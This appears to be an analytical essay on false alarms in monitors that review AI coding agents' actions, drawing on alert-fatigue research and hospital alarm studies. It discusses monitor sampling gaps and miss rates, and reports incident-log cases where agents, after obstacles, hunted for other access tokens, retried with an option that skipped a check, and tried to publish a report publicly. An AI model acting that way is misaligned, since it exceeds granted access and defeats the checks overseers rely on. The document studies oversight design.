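If a monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of acceptable actions, 1,000 tasks of 100 acceptable actions each will produce about 400 false alarms, whether or not the alarms are independent. The number of tasks disturbed depends on how those alarms are distributed among tasks. It is highest, at 400 tasks (40%), if no task gets more than one false alarm, and lowest, at 4 tasks (0.4%), if each affected task gets 100.

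In practice, alerts probably cluster on the work that people most want agents to do. As an invented example, suppose that 95% of tasks are routine and have a false-alarm rate of 0.2% per action, while 5% are of a new kind and have a rate of 4.2%. The average is still 0.4%. If each task takes 100 actions, 18% of the routine tasks and 99% of the new ones would have at least one false alarm. An average from everyday work could therefore hide the fact that a monitor interrupts almost every unfamiliar task.

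Clustering also matters for auto mode's rule that brings in a person after three refusals in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur in only about one in 160,000 tasks of 100 actions each. But after a refusal, an agent will often try something similar, and the monitor may refuse that for the same mistaken reason. The rule could therefore interrupt legitimate work much more often than that.

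A false-alarm rate means little unless its publisher names the unit of review, such as a single action or a whole task. If a company's agents take a million actions in 10,000 tasks, it could truthfully report the same false alarms as affecting 0.4% of actions or a third of tasks. Reviewing each flagged action separately would take about 4,000 reviews. Reading each flagged task once and settling all its alerts together would take about 3,300 reviews if alerts are independent and fewer if they cluster, though each review would take longer.

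Gao notes that testing a monitor on more single actions can't correct for choosing the wrong unit. In the paper's main agent experiment, the unit is a security test case that the agent attempts ten times. That unit suits a system that retries its tasks, but not one that runs each task once. Axelsson faced the same problem in 2000, treated ten log records as one event, and left the question of the right unit to future work.

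Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 had included a refusal from auto mode's monitor. It calls this evidence that the monitor was "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". The figure alone can't support either claim, because it doesn't separate correct refusals from false ones. If each session contained about 26 independent checks, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action would by itself produce refusals in 10% of sessions.

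### Reviewers' time

Assuming each alert took a person five minutes, the full pipeline's alerts on a million actions would take 340 hours, or about four hours for every unacceptable action found. The fast filter alone would take about 7,100 hours and find ten more unacceptable actions, each taking roughly 650 extra hours. Auto mode spares people most of this work by returning refusals to the agent.

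AI companies that monitor their own agents after they have acted send alerts to people, and two have published how many. OpenAI's system reviews its internal coding agents' sessions once they have ended and passes suspicious ones to human reviewers. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the system covered tens of millions of agent runs over five months and produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest level. Many of these alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour.

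At Anthropic, about 50 agent runs a week reach researchers after an automated stage removes false positives, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of a 186-page company document. OpenAI's 1,000 alerts over five months also come to nearly 50 a week. The similarity may be a coincidence, or both companies may have tuned their systems to what a small team can read.

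Fifty alerts a week is a manageable load, but neither figure comes with the share of alerts that proved real or the number of real cases that earlier filters discarded. Anthropic also limits the volume by sampling. According to the blog rud.is, Anthropic's monitors check all of the reasoning output from common agent software and 25% of high-impact tool calls from common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools. At that lowest rate, even a perfect monitor would have only a 1 in 500 chance of catching a single bad run. The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all took place in the traffic sampled at 0.2%, according to the blog.

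GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, notes in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* that Anthropic has published how often its monitors flag artificial attacks but not how often those attacks get through the later filters to a human reviewer. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags every run that employees flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misconduct. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of model output they monitor and the share of test attacks that reach a person. With those numbers, an outsider could tell whether the review queue is short because the filters work well or because they discard real cases.

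### Delays and retries

A false alarm also delays the user's work if the agent stops until a person responds. If every alert halted the agent and alerts were independent, a third of overnight runs with 100 checked actions would be waiting for someone in the morning. Anthropic says that ending the session at each false alarm would be "a serious usability problem" for long tasks, so auto mode lets the agent carry on after a refusal.

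Some evidence suggests that interruptions reduce output. Among customers on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, auto mode users produce about 25% more pull requests. But these users chose the feature, and they may already have been more productive or had work that suited it. Pull request counts also don't measure the value of the work. Because auto mode mainly replaced permission prompts, the comparison is better evidence of how prompts affect output than of how a monitor's false alarms do.

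If each false alarm leads to only one retry, auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4% adds about 4,000 attempts per million actions, which is very few. The checks also use a few extra tokens on every tool call, and since August 2026 Anthropic has covered that cost for users on its individual and Team plans.

The retry causes little trouble only if the agent finds a reasonable alternative, though. In several cases in Anthropic's incident log, an obstacle led an agent to do something worse. After a login error, one agent began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens, which may have been meant for a different task. When another agent's deployment failed a preliminary check, the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. In a third case, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing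 site.

Those cases give reason to doubt that every retry is harmless, although none of those obstacles was a false alarm and auto mode tells a refused agent not to work around the block. The refused action may have been the safest way to finish the task, and if the agent's next attempt is unacceptable, the monitor has about a one in six chance of missing it. Anthropic has not published how often a false refusal leads to an unacceptable second attempt.

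### New approaches that agents abandon

When an agent gives up a good idea after a false alarm and finishes the task in a more conventional way, the loss is hard to see. The user gets a result, the log contains one refusal and a successful retry, and nobody learns that the blocked approach would have been faster or better. Unfamiliar actions are the most likely to raise false alarms, so users should mainly lose the inventive solutions that make agents useful in unforeseen situations.

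The loss could also become permanent. If a developer penalizes an agent for each alert during training, that pushes the agent to avoid anything resembling the flagged actions, even when those actions were acceptable. After enough training, the agent might stop proposing unusual solutions. The monitor's false-alarm rate would then fall, and the developer could mistake that for an improvement.

Both of these costs rest on reasoning, not measurement. To measure them, a researcher would have to give agents the same tasks with and without the monitor, including tasks whose best solution is unusual, and compare the results. Error rates can't replace this comparison. Gao mentions an earlier finding that a critic, a model that evaluates an agent's work, can lower the agent's success rate when it intervenes, even if it is good at telling successes from failures (its area under the ROC curve was 0.94).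 Gao's own experiments compare detection with false alarms and don't measure how much a mistaken block harms the user.

### Users who switch the check off

People who find a check too intrusive can often remove it. Anthropic examined the settings of people who use Claude Code from the command line and found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users had written a rule that let the agent run at least some shell commands without asking. About 5% had allowed every command. Another 43% had allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly the same permission because interpreters can run almost anything. The share of users with a rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

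About 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

These figures measure how many people remove the checks, not why they do. Some may work in an isolated environment where a mistake would do little damage, and a rule that allows one harmless command is sensible configuration. The checks were also permission prompts triggered by fixed rules, not alerts from a monitor that scored each action for suspicion, so fewer people might remove a more selective monitor. Too many interruptions may be one reason people remove the checks. Anthropic says Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

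In a session without a monitor, every unacceptable action is missed. If users bypassed auto mode in 25% of sessions, and unacceptable actions were equally common in all sessions, its overall hit rate would fall from 83% to 62%. Making a monitor stricter can therefore lower its overall hit rate if more users switch it off. The fast filter alone catches 93% of unacceptable actions, ten percentage points more than the full pipeline. But if its 85,000 false alarms per million actions led just over 11% of users to switch it off, and nobody switched off the full pipeline, the fast filter would catch fewer unacceptable actions overall.

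## What alert fatigue is and what it is not

Alert fatigue is a decline in the speed or care of a reviewer's response, caused by earlier exposure to many alerts that needed no action. Slow or careless reviewing doesn't prove alert fatigue by itself, because it can have other causes, such as being on shift for ten hours. Suppose two equally skilled reviewers receive the same alert at the same hour, with the same amount of other work waiting. One has read 300 harmless alerts that week and the other has read 20. If the first takes less care, and other such pairs show the same difference, that difference is alert fatigue.

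Researchers often use the term more loosely. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found that many gave no full definition. Their working definition combines sensory overload, emotional strain and desensitisation. They counted 27 ways of measuring alarm fatigue, 16 of them questionnaires. Only two of the publications used laboratory experiments. When nurses report in a questionnaire that they feel worn down by alarms, their answers can't show whether the cause is false alarms, long shifts or understaffing.

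People often call six different effects alert fatigue. Three of them, habituation, distrust and the rarity of real cases, can cause it in the strict sense, because each can affect a reviewer through the alerts they have already seen. The other three, long watches, overload and too much trust in a machine, can make a reviewer just as slow or careless even without earlier false alarms.

### Repetition and distrust

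Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. It doesn't depend on false alarms. A reviewer who sees the same red banner 40 times a day may stop noticing it even if all 40 alerts were correct. The remedy is to change how the alert looks or to retire it.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for habituation in the records of primary care clinicians around New York. If clinicians habituate, they should accept a new reminder less often after its first months. The study found no such decline for six new reminders sent to 46 clinicians. In an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, however, responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Six reminders are too few to settle whether clinicians habituate, and click records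 can't show whether anyone read the text.

The cry-wolf effect, by contrast, requires false alarms. People learn that a warning is often wrong and trust the next one less. The psychologist Breznitz studied this with threats of an electric shock, and tried to separate the effect of false alarms on fear from their effect on protective action. These experiments fill much of the book *Cry Wolf* (1984). In one, volunteers went through a series of warnings and had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who acted did so straight after the first warning.

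Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured how people respond to unreliable alarms in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*. Students worked on a main task while alarms interrupted them, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded at roughly the rate at which they expected alarms to be true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% responded to either all of the alarms or none of them.

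Matching, or responding to alarms only as often as they are true, is a poor strategy if the alarms look alike and both kinds of error are equally bad. When 75% of alarms are true, someone who always responds makes the right choice 75% of the time. Someone who responds to a random three quarters of them is right only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time, and ignores a quarter of the real emergencies. If people distrust an alarm because it is usually wrong, the remedy is to raise its precision rather than change its colour.

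Distrust doesn't always do damage, though. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 warnings to controllers that two aircraft might come too close, about 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored true alerts or answered them later. They could see the traffic for themselves and often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. Reviewers of AI agents have some of the same protection if they can read the agent's commands and the user's request, but not if they see only a score.

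### Rare cases

A reviewer can trust the monitor, read every alert and still miss the real ones because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in 2005 by asking people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage X-rays. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed about 30% of those cancers. When six radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session, so that half showed cancer, they missed about 12%. No patient's treatment depended on the later session, so rarity may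 not explain the whole gap.

Most of the effect seems to come from a shift in criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Searchers were much stricter about reporting a target when targets were rare, with a standardised difference of 1.8 (researchers usually call 0.8 large). The difference in sensitivity was only 0.13, which could be due to chance. Smaller studies reported bigger shifts in criterion, so 1.8 may be too high, but the direction of the shift is hard to doubt.

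Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a rival account in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose mind wanders reports fewer targets, which can look like a stricter criterion.

Feedback makes the shift larger. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, searchers who learned after every image whether they had been right became stricter than those who got no feedback, by 0.97 on the same scale. Nearly every time, they learned that there had been nothing to find. People who classify single items without feedback can shift the other way, stretching a category that has become rare to include borderline cases. Reviewing alerts is arguably closer to classifying than to searching, so a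 reviewer who never learns how cases turned out might become too suspicious.

The effect has proved hard to reduce, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, from January 2026, still describes it as "particularly stubborn". Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing slower answers. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that raised detection was breaking up longer stretches without feedback with bursts of trials in which targets were common and searchers got feedback. It also made people report more targets that weren't there. Planted test alerts use the same idea as these bursts.

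### Long watches

During the Second World War, British radar observers on submarine patrol over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more blips as their flights went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small jumps, about one a second, and report the occasional double-length jump. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. In many later experiments, accuracy stopped falling within 20 to 35 minutes.

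This is the vigilance decrement, which comes from time on watch. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, recount that Mackworth could reduce or remove it with a half-hour break, a telephone call during the watch, or feedback on performance, but that urging people to pay attention had no effect.

Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about how watchers' performance declines over time. One pair of researchers found that year that watchers became stricter about what they reported, while another pair found that they lost sensitivity. A later analysis of 138 experimental conditions found an average loss of sensitivity with an effect size of 0.71. Some of that loss may be a stricter criterion, though, because Skinner and Giesbrecht's warning about rare false alarms applies here.

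Thomson and colleagues tested that possibility by asking people to pick out words for four-legged animals. One group's list also contained animals without four legs, which were as common as the targets and easy to mistake for them. Sensitivity seemed to fall when measured over all the words, but when measured only on the animal words, it held steady and only the criterion changed. Klein and Feltmate accept that some reported losses of sensitivity are artefacts of this kind but think it would be a mistake to dismiss them all. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes the stronger position that much of the decline is strategic and that motivation and effort drive the change in criterion.

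Expectations may also contribute to the vigilance decrement. Watchers often begin by expecting more signals than there are, and report fewer as they learn the true rate. An analysis of 30 published studies supported this explanation. On this explanation, some of the decrement is a low-prevalence effect that develops gradually.

Someone reading a queue of alerts usually sets the pace, unlike someone watching a dial. Vigilance tends to decline more steeply when events come quickly, even if each event is just as likely to be a signal. So a person watching a live feed of an agent's commands is probably at more risk of this decline than one who opens alerts when ready.

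### Too many alerts or too much trust

A reviewer who needs five minutes per alert can handle 96 in an eight-hour day. If 150 arrive, the reviewer must leave 54 unread or average 3.2 minutes per alert. This is overload, and it can happen on a reviewer's first day. The remedies are more reviewers, less work per alert, or fewer alerts.

Ancker and colleagues found signs of overload in the same records that showed no habituation. Across 112 clinicians, each additional reminder per patient visit was associated with a 30% lower chance that a clinician would accept any given reminder. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Ancker and colleagues treated repeats as a form of overload, though repeats could equally cause habituation or distrust.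 The researchers did not judge which reminders deserved acceptance, so some refusals may have been medically sound.

Automation complacency is a person's failure to check a machine they trust too much. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated it in 1993 with volunteers who weren't pilots. In a flight simulation, the volunteers tracked a target, managed fuel and supervised an automated engine monitor. They caught about a third of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it alternated between high and low reliability. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention, that experts show it too, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. Reducing the competing work and letting people see the machine fail both help.

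A reviewer may distrust a monitor enough to dismiss most of its alerts, yet be complacent enough to assume that an agent is behaving well whenever there are none. Both attitudes can exist in the same person because acting when an alert sounds (compliance) is separate from carrying on when the system is silent (reliance). According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), false alarms reduce compliance, while misses reduce reliance.

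### What a higher threshold changes

Raising the threshold relieves overload and distrust, because fewer alerts arrive and a larger share of them are real. Suppose the monitor from the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 2, checks 100,000 actions, of which 100 are unacceptable.

| Threshold | Alerts | Real cases among them | Precision | Real cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,323 | 50 | 2.2% | 50 |
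| 3 | 151 | 16 | 10.5% | 84 |

The low-prevalence effect should ease a little too, since it depends on the share of alerts that are real. But the reviewers now see a third as many real cases, or two each in a team of eight, so they get little practice at recognizing them. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who trained with frequent signals did better in later tests, whether signals in those tests were frequent or rare.

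The monitor also misses more. In principle this should make people rely less on its silence, but they have to notice the misses first. With an agent monitor, many misses may never be discovered, so people could trust a quieter monitor more than they should.

A break helps someone who has been on watch too long, and it may briefly revive a response to alerts that has weakened through repetition. But when the reviewer returns, the alerts are false just as often, real cases are just as rare, and the backlog has grown. Feedback is harder to recommend because it kept Mackworth's watchers alert but makes people who search for rare targets less willing to report them.

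### Ignoring alerts on purpose

Reviewers who ignore alerts may not be impaired at all, because low precision makes each real case expensive to find. Let p be the precision, B the value of the harm that a review of a real alert prevents, and c the cost of one review. A review is worthwhile only if

pB > c

If p is 1%, the harm has to outweigh the effort of a review by more than 100 times to justify the review. By that standard, a reviewer who stops reading alerts about scratch files is using limited time well. A hospital worker interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said of a system without effective alerts, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there".

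This objection is correct about many alerts. It is also consistent with the definition of alert fatigue, which includes any decline in care that comes from useless alerts, whether or not the decline is a mistake.

But c falls on the reviewer, while the company or its customers usually suffer the harm, so ignoring alerts can make sense for the reviewer and still be disastrous for everyone else. The 1% is also an average. If 10% of alerts about deleted databases are real and only 0.1% of alerts about scratch files are, a reviewer who ignores both is making a serious mistake.

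Bliss and colleagues' experiment also gives some reason to doubt that people make this calculation. When alarms look alike, the calculation favours responding to all or none of them, but only about one in ten students did anything like that. However, the alarms in the experiment differed in urgency, so being somewhat selective was sensible.

### Telling neglect from impaired attention

Suppose a reviewer escalates (passes on for action) 84% of real alerts and 16% of harmless ones, a d′ of 2. Some months later, the reviewer escalates only 42% of the real ones. Any of at least three changes would produce this drop.

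| What changed | Real alerts escalated | Harmless alerts escalated | Measured d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 84% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Stricter criterion | 42% | 1.4% | 2.0 |
| Lower sensitivity | 42% | 16% | 0.8 |
| Half of all alerts dismissed unread, at random | 42% | 8% | 1.2 |

A reviewer who has decided to demand more evidence should make almost no needless escalations, as in the second row. If the reviewer's attention is impaired while reading, real and harmless alerts become harder to tell apart and the needless escalations continue, as in the third row.

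The overall d′ of 1.2 in the last row is misleading, because this reviewer judges alerts as well as ever when reading them. Klein and Feltmate point out that a spell without any responses resembles a stricter criterion combined with a loss of sensitivity. An organisation should therefore calculate d′ only from alerts that the reviewer opened, and have someone else audit a random sample of the rest. A person who skips alerts for good reasons will mostly skip harmless ones, so real cases should be rarer among the unread alerts than among the read ones. If they are equally common in both groups, the reviewer is skipping alerts indiscriminately. Judging by Wickens and colleagues' results, the air traffic controllers would pass this test.

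Even a stricter criterion with full sensitivity doesn't prove that the reviewer made a sound decision, because rare targets produce the same shift. Caruso and colleagues suspect that people learn this shift without meaning to. One way to find out is to tell reviewers that the next batch of alerts concerns live customer databases, or that half of the alerts are real. A deliberately chosen criterion should then loosen at once, while a habit would probably take longer to change.

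All these tests require someone to establish which alerts were real, which takes a lot of work when precision is low. At 1% precision, a set of 5,000 alerts contains only 50 real ones, and a 42% escalation rate measured on those 50 would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

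## Evidence from hospital alarms

Hospital researchers have gone through thousands of alarms by hand to decide which were real, and have filmed nurses to see how quickly they responded. Patient monitors are much simpler than monitors for AI agents, but the people who respond to them are in a similar position. Both groups get many alarms, very few of which matter, and have other work to do.

### How a bedside monitor raises an alarm

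An intensive care monitor tracks a patient's breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen level, and uses electrodes on the skin to track the heart's electrical activity. It raises an alarm when a measurement stays outside its set limits for a few seconds, such as when the heart rate stays above 130 beats per minute. It also raises an alarm when its software detects an abnormal heart rhythm or when a sensor fails.

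*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide and colleagues, 2015) defines a valid alarm as one that correctly identifies the patient's condition. A valid alarm is actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. All other alarms are non-actionable.

Some non-actionable alarms are false, but many are accurate. Brushing one's teeth can cause a false alarm by shaking the electrodes enough to imitate a lethal heart rhythm. In the children's intensive care unit that Bonafide and colleagues studied, however, 95% of heart-rate alarms were valid and only 1% were actionable. Alarms that are valid but non-actionable resemble the benign triggers that security analysts see. Better sensors wouldn't remove them, so someone has to change the alarm limits.

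### A month of alarms in intensive care

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, for 31 days. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. Each bed averaged 187 of these audible alarms per day, or about one every eight minutes.

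Four nurse scientists then classified 12,671 alarms for six serious heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false, which means the precision was about 11%. Precision varied a lot between rhythms.

| Alarm | Number | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers without pumping) | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm from the lower chambers) | 3,861 | 87% |
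| Pause of three seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (usually harmless) | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (a slow rhythm from the lower chambers) | 1,260 | 97% |

One patient produced 45% of the classified alarms, so the overall figure of 88.8% depends heavily on that patient. The patient's heartbeats gave a weak signal in most of the monitor's seven views of the heart, and the software repeatedly registered beats as missing, although one of the other views showed them clearly. A heartbeat was also visible in at least one view in 91% of false asystole alarms. Noisy signals accounted for only about 9% of the false alarms.

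Monitor settings caused many more alarms. One patient had a long-standing irregular rhythm and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the hospital's default limit of 130. Nobody adjusted the settings, and the monitor raised an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. About half were for the high heart rate and the rest were for the irregular rhythm. Staff had turned on the pacemaker setting for only a third of the patients with pacemakers. Without it, the monitor can mistake a paced heartbeat for a dangerous rhythm.

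The largest group of alarms, about 855,000, were for extra heartbeats. In the 1960s doctors thought these beats led to lethal rhythms, so manufacturers built monitors to detect them. In 1989 a clinical trial found that more patients died on drugs that suppress abnormal rhythms than on a placebo. Doctors stopped treating the extra beats, but monitors were still reporting them 24 years later. In this hospital they appeared only as text.

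Drew and colleagues mention a hospital patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that no one on the unit remembered hearing. Government investigators attributed this to alarm fatigue, but a single death can't show how often false alarms slow nurses down, and Drew and colleagues didn't measure how nurses responded.

### Two studies that filmed nurses

Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours at a children's hospital. When an alarm that might signal an emergency sounded with no clinician in the room, they measured how long the nurse took to enter or look in. They also counted the non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. The table gives the response times from their statistical model.

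| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | Ordinary ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

This looks like alert fatigue, and the raw response times partly support that interpretation. On the ward, the median response time after 80 or more alarms was 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than the 9.8 minutes after fewer than 30. But the slowest quarter of responses took more than 57 minutes in the busiest group, compared with more than about 18 minutes in the quietest.

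Workload could produce the same pattern. A nurse with several demanding patients may hear more alarms and have less time to answer them. The study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were. It also cannot separate weariness from learning. The earlier alarms came from the same child, and a nurse who has heard 80 harmless alarms from one bed has good reason to expect the next to be harmless too.

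In 2017 the same team published a larger study with 38 nurses, 100 children and 551 hours of video, and this time it adjusted for such differences. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), exposure to non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time. The simplest explanation is that the earlier result came at least partly from workload or differences between patients.

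Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms in the larger study were actionable, about one every 11 hours of video. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, but it varied widely.

| Circumstance | Response time | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 minutes | 10.4 minutes for other alarms |
| Nurse had one patient | 3.5 minutes | 10.6 minutes with more than two |
| Nurse had under a year's experience | 4.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes with more |
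| Child was on the complex care service | 5.3 minutes | 11.1 minutes if not |
| Child had already had an alarm that needed intervention | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes if not |
| No family in the room | 6.3 minutes | 11.7 minutes with family |

Responses also slowed by 15% with each hour of the shift, according to Becker's Hospital Review in *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*. If that rate held throughout the shift, a response eight hours in would take about three times as long as one at the start. The cause could be ordinary tiredness, the vigilance decrement or a growing backlog of work.

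The 2017 result doesn't rule out alert fatigue. More than 99% of alarms on this unit were non-actionable, so every nurse had probably heard thousands of them before filming began, and another 50 in two hours may have made little difference. To detect a long-term effect, researchers would need to compare these nurses with similar nurses who had worked on units with fewer alarms. Experienced nurses' slower responses could be a long-term effect of alarm exposure, but they could also reflect a growing skill at recognising alarms that can wait.

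### Sorting alarms by severity

There is some evidence for that skill. *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reports that nurses reached the bedside in under a minute on average when the alarm was actionable, and infers that they were very good at predicting which alarms would matter. Bonafide and colleagues think that nurses quickly and intuitively guess how likely an alarm is to be life-threatening. Most of the circumstances in the table would help them guess. A child with a complex illness is more likely to be in trouble, and a parent at the bedside can call for help.

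I would still be careful with the figure of under a minute, because it rests on at most 50 alarms and the speed of the response may affect which alarms count as actionable. Suppose a child's oxygen level dips for two minutes. A nurse who arrives after 40 seconds may give oxygen, which makes the alarm actionable, while one who arrives after ten minutes finds that the level has recovered and does nothing. The definition in the 2015 study is meant to prevent this by including alarms that should have led to treatment, but reviewers have to recognise those from a video.

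In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) studied 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. About 86% were technical. For the rest, the median time staff took to confirm an alarm on the monitor was 11 seconds for high-severity alarms, such as those for a stopped heart, and 132 seconds for low-severity ones.

High-severity alarms took only one second longer to confirm for every 128 extra alarms an hour. The two busier departments averaged about 120 alarms an hour, so doubling their load would add roughly a second. Low-severity alarms took a second longer for every 4.8 extra alarms an hour, so 128 extra would add about 27 seconds. The gap is much smaller relative to the median confirmation times, with a slowdown of 9% for high-severity alarms and 20% for low-severity ones.

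So staff under pressure seem to keep answering the serious alarms and let the less serious ones wait. The monitors do much of this sorting by giving each level of severity its own sound. Staff must also confirm a high-severity alarm by hand at the bedside, while a low-severity alarm stops by itself if the patient's measurements return to normal. Some staff may therefore have confirmed alarms quickly to stop the noise. Johansson and colleagues couldn't tell which alarms were true or what staff did for the patient afterwards.

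The 20 interviews suggest another reason staff ignore alarms. Almost everyone said the whole team shared responsibility for them, and one physician described colleagues who don't react because they assume the alarm is someone else's problem. Hiring more people wouldn't necessarily change that assumption.

Making urgent alarms easier to recognise seems to help. According to *Alarm customization improves nurse response times*, from the nursing leadership association AONL, researchers at Ohio State University added a distinctive tone and a spoken message to alarms that needed immediate action, and nurses responded 15% to 59% faster. In the 2015 Philadelphia study, by contrast, the text message on a nurse's phone gave only the room number and the word "monitor".

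### What happened when hospitals cut alarms

Hospitals can usually remove a large share of their alarms. The harder thing to establish is whether patients are as safe afterwards.

*Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues, 2021) describes a project with newborns on extra oxygen at the Mayo Clinic. Staff aimed to keep each baby's blood oxygen between 90% and 95%, and the monitors used the same numbers as alarm limits. But the babies were in that range only half the time, so crossing a limit was normal. The team widened the limits in steps to 86–97%, made the monitors wait 20 seconds instead of 10 before sounding, and tried a new sensor. The most common type of alarm fell from 14 per patient-hour to 5, and the babies still spent half their time in the target range.

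The staff's opinions showed no statistically significant change. Before the project, 84% agreed that frequent alarms reduce trust and lead people to ignore them, and afterwards 91% did. The share who had seen alarm fatigue delay a response to an urgent situation went from 37% to 34%. Staff may have answered from years of experience, so such questions are a poor way to detect an improvement over a few months. Five alarms an hour from each baby may also still be too many.

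A children's hospital achieved a similar reduction, from 71 alarm notifications per monitored bed per day to 22. Emergency team calls and transfers to intensive care didn't change, according to a summary of the study by Philips (2026), which sells patient monitors. These are the right outcomes to measure, but they are so rare that a small increase would be hard to detect. In the month that Drew and colleagues studied, 17 patients had a cardiac or respiratory arrest. A monthly count of that size varies by about four through chance alone, so nobody would notice two more caused by a new alarm setting.

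Unlike a higher threshold, a delay removes alarms for brief events and postpones alarms for lasting ones. Drew and colleagues counted 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Of these episodes, 25 lasted at least ten seconds, including 12 that lasted at least 30 seconds and were all life-threatening. A ten-second delay would have removed 85% of the true alarms and kept the alarms for all 12 emergencies. A 30-second delay would have left only the emergencies, but staff would have learned of each one 30 seconds late. Drew and colleagues considered that delay too extreme.

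Short alarms are common. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, and 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. A short alarm could still have been useful if it ended because a nurse stepped in. Observers at the Mayo Clinic monitored alarms for an hour and found that 128 of 131 that stopped by themselves had needed no intervention.

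Experiments can separate the effect of alarms from that of workload. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018) put 30 nurses and nursing assistants in a simulated ward. Half faced 18 alarms, of which 8 were actionable. The other half faced 11, because the researchers had removed 7 non-actionable ones. The second group addressed 87% of its alarms and handled 2.6% incorrectly, compared with 69% and 9.5% in the first group.

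The lower error rate is good evidence that removing useless alarms improves the handling of the rest. The response rate is weaker evidence, because the first group addressed more alarms per person (about 12, against 9 or 10) and the paper doesn't break these down by type. People who correctly skipped only the useless alarms would also have had a low response rate.

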